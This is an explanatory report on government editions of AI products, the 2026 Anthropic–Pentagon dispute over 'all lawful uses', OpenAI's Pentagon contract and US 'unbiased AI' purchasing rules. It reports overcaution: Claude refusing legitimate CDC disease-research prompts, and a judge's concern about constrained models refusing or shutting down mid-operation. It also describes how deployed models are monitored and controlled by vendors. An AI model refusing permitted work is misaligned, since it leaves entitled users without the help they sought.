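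By 2026 the newest models were reaching government clouds much faster. AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported in July that GovCloud had both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic's Teresa Carlson* says Fable 5.1 was released commercially at the beginning of September. Amazon added it to GovCloud that week or soon after, and by September 9 agencies could also use it in Anthropic's own government product, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

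Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model for cybersecurity, took longer. Selected organisations were using an early version by April 2026, but GovCloud did not get a Mythos model until November 30, when Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced it. Accreditation may not be the main reason for the delay, since Anthropic also limited commercial customers' access to Mythos. Even in GovCloud, security teams have to apply and pass Anthropic's checks before using the model.

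### The case against federal-only products

On July 25, 2024, OMB replaced the original FedRAMP memorandum with M-24-15, which discourages the separate government clouds that many providers had built. *M-24-15 Section II. Vision* says the programme "should not incentivize or require" companies to build "separate, dedicated offerings" for agencies.

OMB gave two reasons. Providers put most of their money, security maintenance and new features into their main commercial products, so an agency that buys a special edition misses some of that work. And a provider that improves its security to satisfy FedRAMP has an incentive to build the improvement into its core service, "benefiting all customers". In effect, OMB was deliberately trying to make a purchasing requirement spread. JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, notes that separate government offerings were common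 at the time and that OMB wanted providers to build the federal requirements into their services for everyone.

The delays in the table support OMB's first reason. The second is a prediction, and whether it holds depends on the control. A provider might reasonably give all its customers better protection against stolen passwords, because most of them want it, but it is unlikely to hire only US citizens to run its data centres in Frankfurt or Mumbai. In the decision rule, L (the loss from giving everyone the change) is small for the password protection and very large for a worldwide citizenship requirement.

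FedRAMP 20x, a reform that GSA launched in March 2025, makes it easier to bring an ordinary commercial product into the programme. The traditional process produces hundreds of pages describing how a provider meets each control. Under 20x, the provider supplies more of the evidence automatically, in a form that computers can check, and doesn't need an agency sponsor first. M-24-15 had already called for such automation and for alternative routes to approval.

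Anthropic is using the new route for Claude Enterprise, its standard product for large organisations. In the autumn of 2026 it was seeking approval at the Moderate level and had no confirmed date for a decision. If it succeeds, agencies with suitable data will be able to buy the same product as a bank or a university. However, ITAR and the Pentagon's rules remain in force under both M-24-15 and 20x, so some customers will still need a separate cloud. AI companies also kept launching government editions after OMB published M-24-15.

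### What is separate in four AI products

The four products below show how much of an AI service a vendor can separate without changing the model. The table describes ChatGPT Gov as it was at launch.

| Layer | Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 (2024) | ChatGPT Gov (2025) | Gemini for Government (2025) | Claude for Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A cloud with no internet connection | The agency's own Azure account | Google's shared cloud, with extra controls | A separate environment on Palantir's approved platform |
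| Data and logs | Inside the isolated cloud | Under the agency's control | Under federal controls in Google Cloud | Conversations stay on users' devices, and the service records no content |
| Interface | Few public details | Close to ChatGPT Enterprise | Google's business AI tools | The commercial desktop application, but no website or mobile access |
| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini models | New commercial models shortly after release |
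| Trained refusals and classifiers | Not disclosed | Microsoft's filters, but no full comparison with ChatGPT | No full comparison disclosed | Not disclosed |

Microsoft spent about 18 months on the GPT-4 system for intelligence agencies. Officials could ask the model about secret files, but it did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not appear in its answers to another. Microsoft described the model as GPT-4, which suggests that the agencies got the standard weights, but it did not publish a comparison of the model's refusals or filters with those of the public version. Because the system was isolated from the internet, Microsoft could not update it online as usual. A fix for the public version would reach the agencies only when someone transferred it to the isolated system.

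OpenAI took a less extreme approach with ChatGPT Gov. An agency could install it in either Microsoft's commercial cloud or Azure Government and apply its own rules on access and storage. The models ran on a Microsoft service that already had business customers. Microsoft applied its own content filters there and could change them for approved customers without changing the models' weights. OpenAI did not announce a separate government model, but it is hard to tell from this how closely ChatGPT Gov's refusals and other safeguards matched those of ordinary ChatGPT. When GSA negotiated a government-wide deal with OpenAI in August 2025, it chose ChatGPT Enterprise, the general business product.

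Google has relied less on separate data centres. Its Assured Workloads service lets a customer restrict where data is stored and which employees can support the account, while the work runs on the same cloud infrastructure that companies use. Gemini for Government, which Google and GSA announced in August 2025, follows this approach. The extra controls are largely configuration settings, like the federal settings for Windows, and regulated companies can buy Assured Workloads too. Google's cloud also lets customers adjust some of the filters on Gemini's answers, so filtering government answers differently would not require a separate model.

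### Inside Claude for Government

Anthropic publishes more detail about its government edition. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, runs a platform called FedStart that lets other software companies work inside its approved environment. BigDATAwire reported that Anthropic would host its government application this way on Google Cloud. Anthropic therefore did not have to build an accredited environment from scratch. Renting one lowers F (the cost of a separate version) in the decision rule, much as ready-made consent tools made it cheaper for websites to treat Europeans differently.

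The government desktop application is mostly the commercial one. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) says the government version is built on the same application the company's business customers use. Its features were ready for general release on September 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) promises "near-feature parity" with the commercial products. The remaining differences include the lack of a website and mobile access.

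The government service differs from Anthropic's public one mostly in how users connect to it and what records are kept. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes a dedicated address and a separate sign-in system, both independent of Anthropic's public websites, and personal Claude accounts don't work there. The application sends no error or usage reports to Anthropic. Conversations stay on the user's computer, and the service passes requests to the model without storing a copy. Information leaves the approved environment only in web searches, so by default Claude shows the user the exact search text and waits for approval.

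Agencies can also restrict which websites Claude's tools may reach, block individual tools or require a person to approve each use. These controls limit the actions Claude can take as an agent, such as editing files and running programs. They can prevent harm, but an administrator sets them for one organisation. Anthropic refers security reviewers to its general desktop documentation for the underlying mechanisms, such as the sealed-off part of the computer where Claude runs code. Other organisations can therefore use at least some of the same mechanisms, although it is unclear whether government demand led Anthropic to build them.

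Before Claude Code was added to the government application, Anthropic told public-sector customers in an FAQ that the application gets "our latest commercial model releases". Its later guide says that new models typically arrive shortly after their commercial release. This strongly suggests that the government and commercial models share weights, and therefore the same trained refusals. But Anthropic doesn't state in its government documentation that every safeguard is the same, or disclose whether the classifiers around the government service use the same rules and thresholds as the commercial ones.

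The privacy rules make data safer, but they may also make misuse harder to detect. A classifier can check a request as it passes through without keeping a copy, but Anthropic's staff cannot later search government conversations for a pattern of misuse, because they don't have them. The agency can collect records of which tools Claude used and whether a user approved each action. Those records don't include the conversation either, so the agency would need to examine users' computers to see everything that happened.

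Terms of use can also differ. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's usage policy for selected agencies that leave in place its restrictions on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking. These exceptions are contractual and do not by themselves require another model. But Anthropic does have separate models for classified work, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says they refuse less when handling classified information.

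### How large a customer the government is

Prices in the first round of government-wide deals are a poor measure of demand because the vendors charged almost nothing. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year and Google 47 cents. These offers made sense mainly as a way to win future business.

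The vendors have since begun charging by usage. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that the price of OpenAI's new agreement with GSA depends on consumption. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) adds that the agreement replaced a flat fee when the Anthropic and Google deals were also about to expire. Anthropic's October agreement gives agencies a 40% discount with no minimum spending, and extends it to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

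In March 2026, Anthropic expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year, according to court filings reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The public-sector forecast is roughly 0.7% of that later total. The federal share is smaller still because the forecast includes state and local governments.

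That percentage could be too low by now. Anthropic made the forecast before much of its growth in government, and it says that use across federal civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year. Its October announcement estimates that the new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that came from the 40% discount, public bodies would pay $1.5 billion for products with a list price of $2.5 billion. If they spent it all in one year, it would be about 2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic gives no period for the estimate, so the annual figure may well be lower.

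This puts the government closer to where it stood as a car buyer in the 1960s, with perhaps 1% of sales, than as a computer buyer in the 1990s, with 5 to 10%. A single contract matters even less. The Pentagon contract that the administration cancelled in early 2026 was worth $200 million (Minevich, 2026, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*). Anthropic took in that much revenue in little more than a day in the third quarter.

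Losing the government as a customer can cost a vendor more than the government's own payments. In the March filings, Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work were directly at risk. He put the possible loss across the whole business at several billion, because contractors and private customers might also leave. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government, but they can usually meet its hosting rules with a separate environment for agencies.

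### Which security measures commercial customers received

Rules about American staff, American locations and classified networks have mostly affected only the hosting layer. Amazon can meet ITAR in GovCloud without reorganising the data centres that serve companies elsewhere. Anthropic can likewise keep officials' conversations off its servers without doing the same for the public. These arrangements can be expensive to build, and they protect government data but not the data of members of the public who use the same model.

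The clearest exception is FedRAMP Moderate. Amazon supports it for Claude in Bedrock in its ordinary eastern and western US regions, so agencies and private companies can use a service in the same data centres under many of the same security controls. Google supports the stricter FedRAMP High level on infrastructure that private companies also use, although a customer must still set up the extra restrictions. Both providers therefore have a reason to make basic security practices standard, such as quickly repairing known flaws in the shared machines, and private customers benefit too.

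Claude Enterprise is a smaller example. An outside assessor has attested that it meets NIST's requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government data that is not classified. These requirements apply mainly to contractors that hold such data. Anthropic met them in the product it sells to large organisations generally, so a hospital that buys it uses a service that passed the same assessment. But the attestation is not a government approval, and customers can read it only under a confidentiality agreement.

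These certificates don't show how much security government requirements added. Anthropic also holds commercial certifications for information security and AI management, which private customers often request, and earning those may already have required much of the same work. The effect of its FedRAMP 20x application is also uncertain. If Anthropic has to strengthen Claude Enterprise to pass, every organisation that buys it will get the stronger version, but if the product passes unchanged, other customers will only learn more about security they already had.

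## Claude Gov and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Most government editions of AI products differ from the commercial ones in where the model runs and who can read the records. Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 as a set of models for national security agencies, also differs in how the model behaves. These agencies wanted fewer restrictions, so if the change had spread, the public would have received a less restricted model. In 2026 the Pentagon also demanded looser terms of use. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from much more than one contract.

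### A model that refuses less

Anthropic designed Claude Gov around feedback from its government customers and limits it to people who work in classified environments. The models can run in top secret systems, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Claude Gov is separate from Claude for Government, a desktop application that appears to use the commercial models.

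The Claude Gov models refuse less when they handle classified material, which is the only change Anthropic lists that removes a restriction. The other changes concern skills, such as understanding intelligence and defence documents, knowing languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data.

Fewer refusals don't necessarily make the model more dangerous when its users have security clearances. A developer has good reason to make a public chatbot cautious with a document stamped "Top Secret", because whoever uploaded it may have stolen it. An analyst with a clearance is allowed to read the document, so a refusal only gets in the way. If the public chatbot also refused less, it could help someone exploit a leak.

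Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. But models can get different results on the same tests, and the company's announcement gives no refusal rates for Claude Gov or the other models.

### What the lawsuits revealed

The later dispute made much more detail public. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial Claude and notes that Claude Gov has only some of them.

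The first safety layer is training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is a set of safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores.

The third layer is the usage policy. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

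Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans, so they depended on the Pentagon keeping to its contract. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change a deployed model, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone relies on it.

Lin also reports that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had the general commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Disease researchers can have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but most people who ask the same questions can't show that they have such reasons. Anthropic treated the refusals as one customer's problem, and nothing in Lin's account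 suggests that it loosened the model's restrictions for everyone.

### The demand and the refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from documents released in a lawsuit, that each contract was worth up to $200 million. By then the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for months under the restricted policy and had not treated the restrictions as a security risk.

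That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. (A GSA draft for civilian purchases has its own wording against refusals.)

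Lin's earlier ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), records that the demand covered "all versions of Claude". The demand applied to whichever version the Pentagon and its contractors used, and the Pentagon didn't ask Anthropic to lift restrictions for anyone else.

The Pentagon's case was about who makes military decisions. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and Hegseth argued that a company's terms of service should not add limits or give its executives a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. In his view, this gave the company an approval role in the chain of command and required the military to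 accept serious operational risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic denied wanting any say in how the military conducts its missions, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it couldn't accept the bans.

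The decision rule predicts this case poorly. A separate clause for the Pentagon would have taken almost no effort to write, and the contract was worth a lot, so a vendor that cared only about profit should have signed. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. The company may also have feared losing staff or customers, but its refusal looks more like a matter of principle than a calculation about one contract.

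On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

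### Two designations and two rulings

On March 4 Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different law. These laws let officials exclude suppliers that might sabotage or spy on sensitive systems, and the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Anthropic challenged one designation in Lin's court in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, where it stressed in its brief that the two rested on separate legal authority (Anthropic, 2026).

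Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government had first justified the designation by saying that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation. By August it had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued instead that it did not trust the company, citing Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, and written, "I think we are very close here."

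The appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the label.

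On September 25 the same two judges upheld the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate a company that had refused these uses, and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

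Lin found that Anthropic can't switch off a model it has already delivered, which addresses part of that worry. But any vendor's model could still refuse a task during an operation because of how its developer trained it, and removing a ban from the contract would not prevent that.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product, and said the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company petitioned the full court on October 13. The case was still open in mid-November.

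By December 2026, therefore, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was in force. Lin's rulings also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. GSA, which had removed Claude from its own AI platform in February, signed its discount agreement with Anthropic in October. The Pentagon has been moving its work to other vendors. In September, Michael said that about 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said it had been a mistake to depend on one model, whoever made it. A buyer with several suppliers can more easily drop one that insists on a restriction.

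### What OpenAI agreed to

Late on February 27, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) called these conditions "functionally identical" to those the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had apparently not yet signed a formal contract.

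The contract language that OpenAI published the next day is less similar. The main clause in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic would not allow without exceptions. The clauses after it add limits. The system may not control autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and the contract lists the surveillance laws that apply.

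On March 2 OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance, which prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The clause on purchased data addresses one of Anthropic's main concerns, that the law lagged behind AI's ability to piece together publicly available information. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

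OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It hosts the models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", computers inside equipment such as drones. It keeps full discretion over its safeguards, including classifiers it can run and update itself. OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the government. The company says it will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

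OpenAI argued that its approach was safer than that of other developers, which had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's description of Claude Gov partly supports this criticism. Anthropic's written bans were firmer, but it could not see or block violations. OpenAI accepted looser wording but kept more technical control.

Michael's memo recommending the designation warned of similar control by Anthropic, saying the company might disable a model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this once it had delivered Claude, whereas OpenAI can change the classifiers around its models while the Pentagon is using them. The government responded in court that it didn't trust Anthropic, so the technical arrangement mattered less than which company ran it.

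A presidential memo in June requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the armed forces depend on. If a stricter classifier counts as a modification, OpenAI may now need that approval before it tightens its own safeguards.

### Doubts about the wording

Amodei, one of the harshest critics of OpenAI's deal, called its safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. He also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He runs a competitor that had just lost the business, so his judgement needs support from the text of the deal.

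The text supports some of the doubt. The weapons clause prohibits autonomous use only where a rule already requires human control, so it adds little if the rules allow a weapon to act alone. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. But in the published extract, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that fixes which version applies, and the clause also refers more generally to "applicable law". A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the extract doesn't establish it.

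The March wording on surveillance is stronger because it names a practice that might otherwise be legal. Its weak point is the word "intentionally". Anthropic had worried that a model would gather more about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on deliberate surveillance doesn't cover that.

Hosting the models in the cloud makes it harder to build them into a drone that has to work without a connection. It does less to limit their use before a weapon is launched, such as sorting through intelligence to suggest targets. OpenAI's classifiers and staff might notice such use, but outsiders cannot check how reliably they would on a classified network.

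Another doubt concerns the model itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 contract requested a version with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal, both sides agreed to an amendment with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed version doesn't contain it.

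A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle hours later to disregard that confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. The records show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to build one.

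### Which layers moved

A buyer can ask a vendor to change a model's trained behaviour, the safeguards around the model or the terms of use. The table separates these three kinds of change for Claude Gov, the Pentagon's later demand and OpenAI's deal.

| What the buyer can change | Claude Gov | Pentagon's demand to Anthropic | OpenAI's classified deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Refuses less with classified material | Not the main dispute | OpenAI says it supplies only safety-trained models |
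| Safeguards around the model | A monitor that cannot block anything | Not the main dispute | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
| Terms of use | Fewer restrictions, but two bans stayed | All lawful uses, which Anthropic refused | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to existing rules |
| Known change for the public | None | None | None |

Claude Gov differed from the public product in all three respects, and Anthropic could make the changes without altering what it sold to anyone else. Its national security customers already had their own models, usage policy and classified networks, so F (the cost of a separate version) was low. Under the decision rule, a variant is the expected result, because F was low and releasing the looser version to everyone could have led to misuse and lawsuits.

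The dispute with the Pentagon was mostly about the terms, which are the easiest layer to vary. The two bans were sentences in a usage policy, though news reports often described Anthropic as refusing to remove guardrails from its technology. If Anthropic had dropped the bans, the same Claude Gov model could have run on the same computers the next day. The model might still have refused some tasks, in which case the Pentagon would also have had to ask for a change in training.

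OpenAI's deal also changed the terms for one customer, and there is no sign that the company loosened ChatGPT's public usage rules to match. The versions of commercial models on GenAI.mil are variants for military users. Vincent describes them as "government-tuned", though it is unclear whether this means different training or only different settings.

### Pressure on the whole company

If a government can drive away a vendor's private customers as well as cancel its own contract, the vendor might change its whole business to satisfy the government, even though it could build a separate variant for government use. The measures against Anthropic are the best test of this argument so far.

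The threat affected customers outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, and some customers ended their contracts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court they didn't know whether the Pentagon would reject products that already contained code written by Claude.

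Much of this fear was about restrictions that the law did not allow. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He also agreed that the designation would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude Code licence to write software for a national security system. A customer that dropped Claude in the first week would not have known either of these things.

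Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, but it kept the two bans, and there is no evidence that it changed the public Claude in response. This is only a partial test, because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. A longer blacklisting might have forced Anthropic to give in, and a company less committed to these limits might have given in at once.

But Anthropic could have satisfied Hegseth by deleting two bans from one customer's terms, without changing anything for the public. If he had used the Defense Production Act, it would have forced the company to serve the government, not to loosen the product for everyone. Pressure on the whole company would probably affect all users mainly when the government objects to the public product itself, or when the vendor can't tell which concession would be enough.

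The blacklisting did affect some people outside the Pentagon by changing which model they could use. Staff at civilian agencies lost access to Claude for a time, and people who relied on contractors that switched vendors got another company's model, with different safeguards. Ordinary subscribers kept access to Claude, except for the two models that a separate government order suspended in June. One US official told Vincent in September that they paid for Claude at home, where they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

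## The US "unbiased AI" purchasing rules

The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic concerned what one department could do with a model. In July 2025 President Trump had already signed an executive order on how language models bought by all federal agencies should answer questions. The order comes closer to a direct test than any earlier case, because the government set requirements for the models' behaviour while its vendors sold the same models to the public.

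### Two principles for federal models

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lets agencies buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas", for which Trump's example was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

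That last exception gives vendors an easy way to comply. Trump told OMB to let them satisfy the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A developer that had built in a contested judgment could therefore publish it and leave the model unchanged. A vendor that broke the contract's terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time could lose the contract and have to pay the agency's costs of removing the system.

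Formally, the order covers only government purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. But his complaints were about products for the public. One was about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. After public ridicule that month, Google stopped all users from generating pictures of people with Gemini, 17 months before the order.

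Commentators disagreed about how vendors would respond. TechCrunch reported on the day of the signing that the order could change how American companies train their models, which would affect everyone who used them. The Foundation for American Innovation later warned, in its comment on a contract clause that grew out of the order, that vendors would instead create separate products for the government.

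The decision rule doesn't predict whether the order's neutrality requirement will spread to every user. F (the cost of a separate version) is tiny, because a system prompt that tells a model to stay neutral costs almost nothing. But L (the loss from giving everyone the change) may also be tiny, or even negative, since many private customers would also prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides. If so, a vendor might make the change for everyone, but it would have had a reason to do so even without the order.

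### What OMB asked for

Trump gave OMB 120 days to issue instructions, and it took 141. OMB director Russell Vought issued the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) on December 11, 2025. It required agencies to put the principles into all new contracts for language models. Where practicable, agencies were also to amend existing contracts before extending them. By March 11, 2026, they had to give their staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. National security systems were exempt, though Vought encouraged the people in charge of them to follow the same rules.

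Most of the memorandum is about documents. An agency that wants to buy a language model must request at least these four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way to send feedback about answers that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

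The large developers already published the first three for all their customers. This minimum may have required some work from a small vendor, but OpenAI or Google could meet it with existing web pages.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, which includes the European Union and, read literally, California. A vendor with one worldwide model would have to list every such change, while a vendor with a separate federal version might have none to list. The question gives vendors a slight reason to keep a separate federal version, although Vought attached no penalty to any answer.

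Vought's memo, M-26-04, sets no passing score, so a vendor can't tell from it how neutral a model has to be. The Energy Star label for office computers, by contrast, had a limit of 30 watts, which any engineer could measure. The features agencies may ask about include system instructions that a customer adds to the vendor's own. An agency that wanted more cautious answers on abortion or immigration could write such instructions itself, without changing the answers other customers get.

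Many agencies also buy models through resellers or as part of other software. Vought acknowledged that these sellers may know little about how the developer trained the model, and that changing the product itself depends on the developer's willingness to help. A reseller can add a filter or a system prompt, but it can't retrain the model.

The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Two years is a short time for a developer deciding whether to redesign its training to meet a federal rule, and the next administration might want the opposite of what the rule requires.

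### The March draft and its ban on refusals

GSA then wrote a standard clause for its own AI contracts. It published the first draft on March 6, 2026, as part of an update to the GSA Schedule, the set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Vendors had two weeks to comment. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that GSA extended the deadline to April 3 after requests from industry and left the clause out of the Schedule update.

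The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond Trump's two principles. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under its terms, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, meaning limits that the vendor chose and no law requires. GSA published the draft one week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the wording applied the Pentagon's position in that dispute to civilian purchasing.

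GSA added that the ban did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it applied mainly to the parts of a product outside the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) reads the ban as limiting the filters and other guardrails that act while a model is running. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* notes that the clause would also have overridden the vendor's terms of service. For example, a vendor might follow a single company policy by using both a classifier and trained refusals to stop questions about dangerous germs. For a federal laboratory, it would have had to turn off the classifier but could apparently have kept the trained refusals.

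As with Claude Gov, the likely result was a looser variant for the government alone.

Another part of the draft would have made it even harder for the government's requirements to spread to other users. If a vendor changed a model specifically for the government under the contract, including by further training, the change counted as a "Custom Development". The government would own it, and the vendor would need written permission to use it for anyone else. So if GSA had paid a vendor to train a more truthful version of its model, the vendor could not have sold that version to the public without permission. The definition excluded anything a vendor developed independently, without the government's confidential information or specifications, so a vendor could still improve its model at its own expense and sell the same product to agencies and everyone else. OMB's cloud security policy, by contrast,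 encourages providers to build federal improvements into their general products.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) (2026), all civil-liberties groups, argued that the draft would make AI tools less safe. They expected the refusal ban to force vendors to provide outputs regardless of the risk. They also considered the ban contradictory, because many refusals come from training, which GSA said vendors need not change. The draft's "eyes off" rules restricted when a vendor's staff could look at government data, and the groups feared that this would interfere with routine safety checks. They also saw a contradiction in a neutrality rule that singled out one viewpoint, DEI, as disfavoured.

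The groups feared that the draft would strip safeguards from the vendors that signed and drive away the most responsible ones. Anthropic had just shown that a company might give up government business over such terms. But the direct harm would have fallen on federal users and people affected by agencies' decisions. The draft didn't require vendors to drop safeguards for their other customers, and the groups didn't argue in their comment that vendors would do so.

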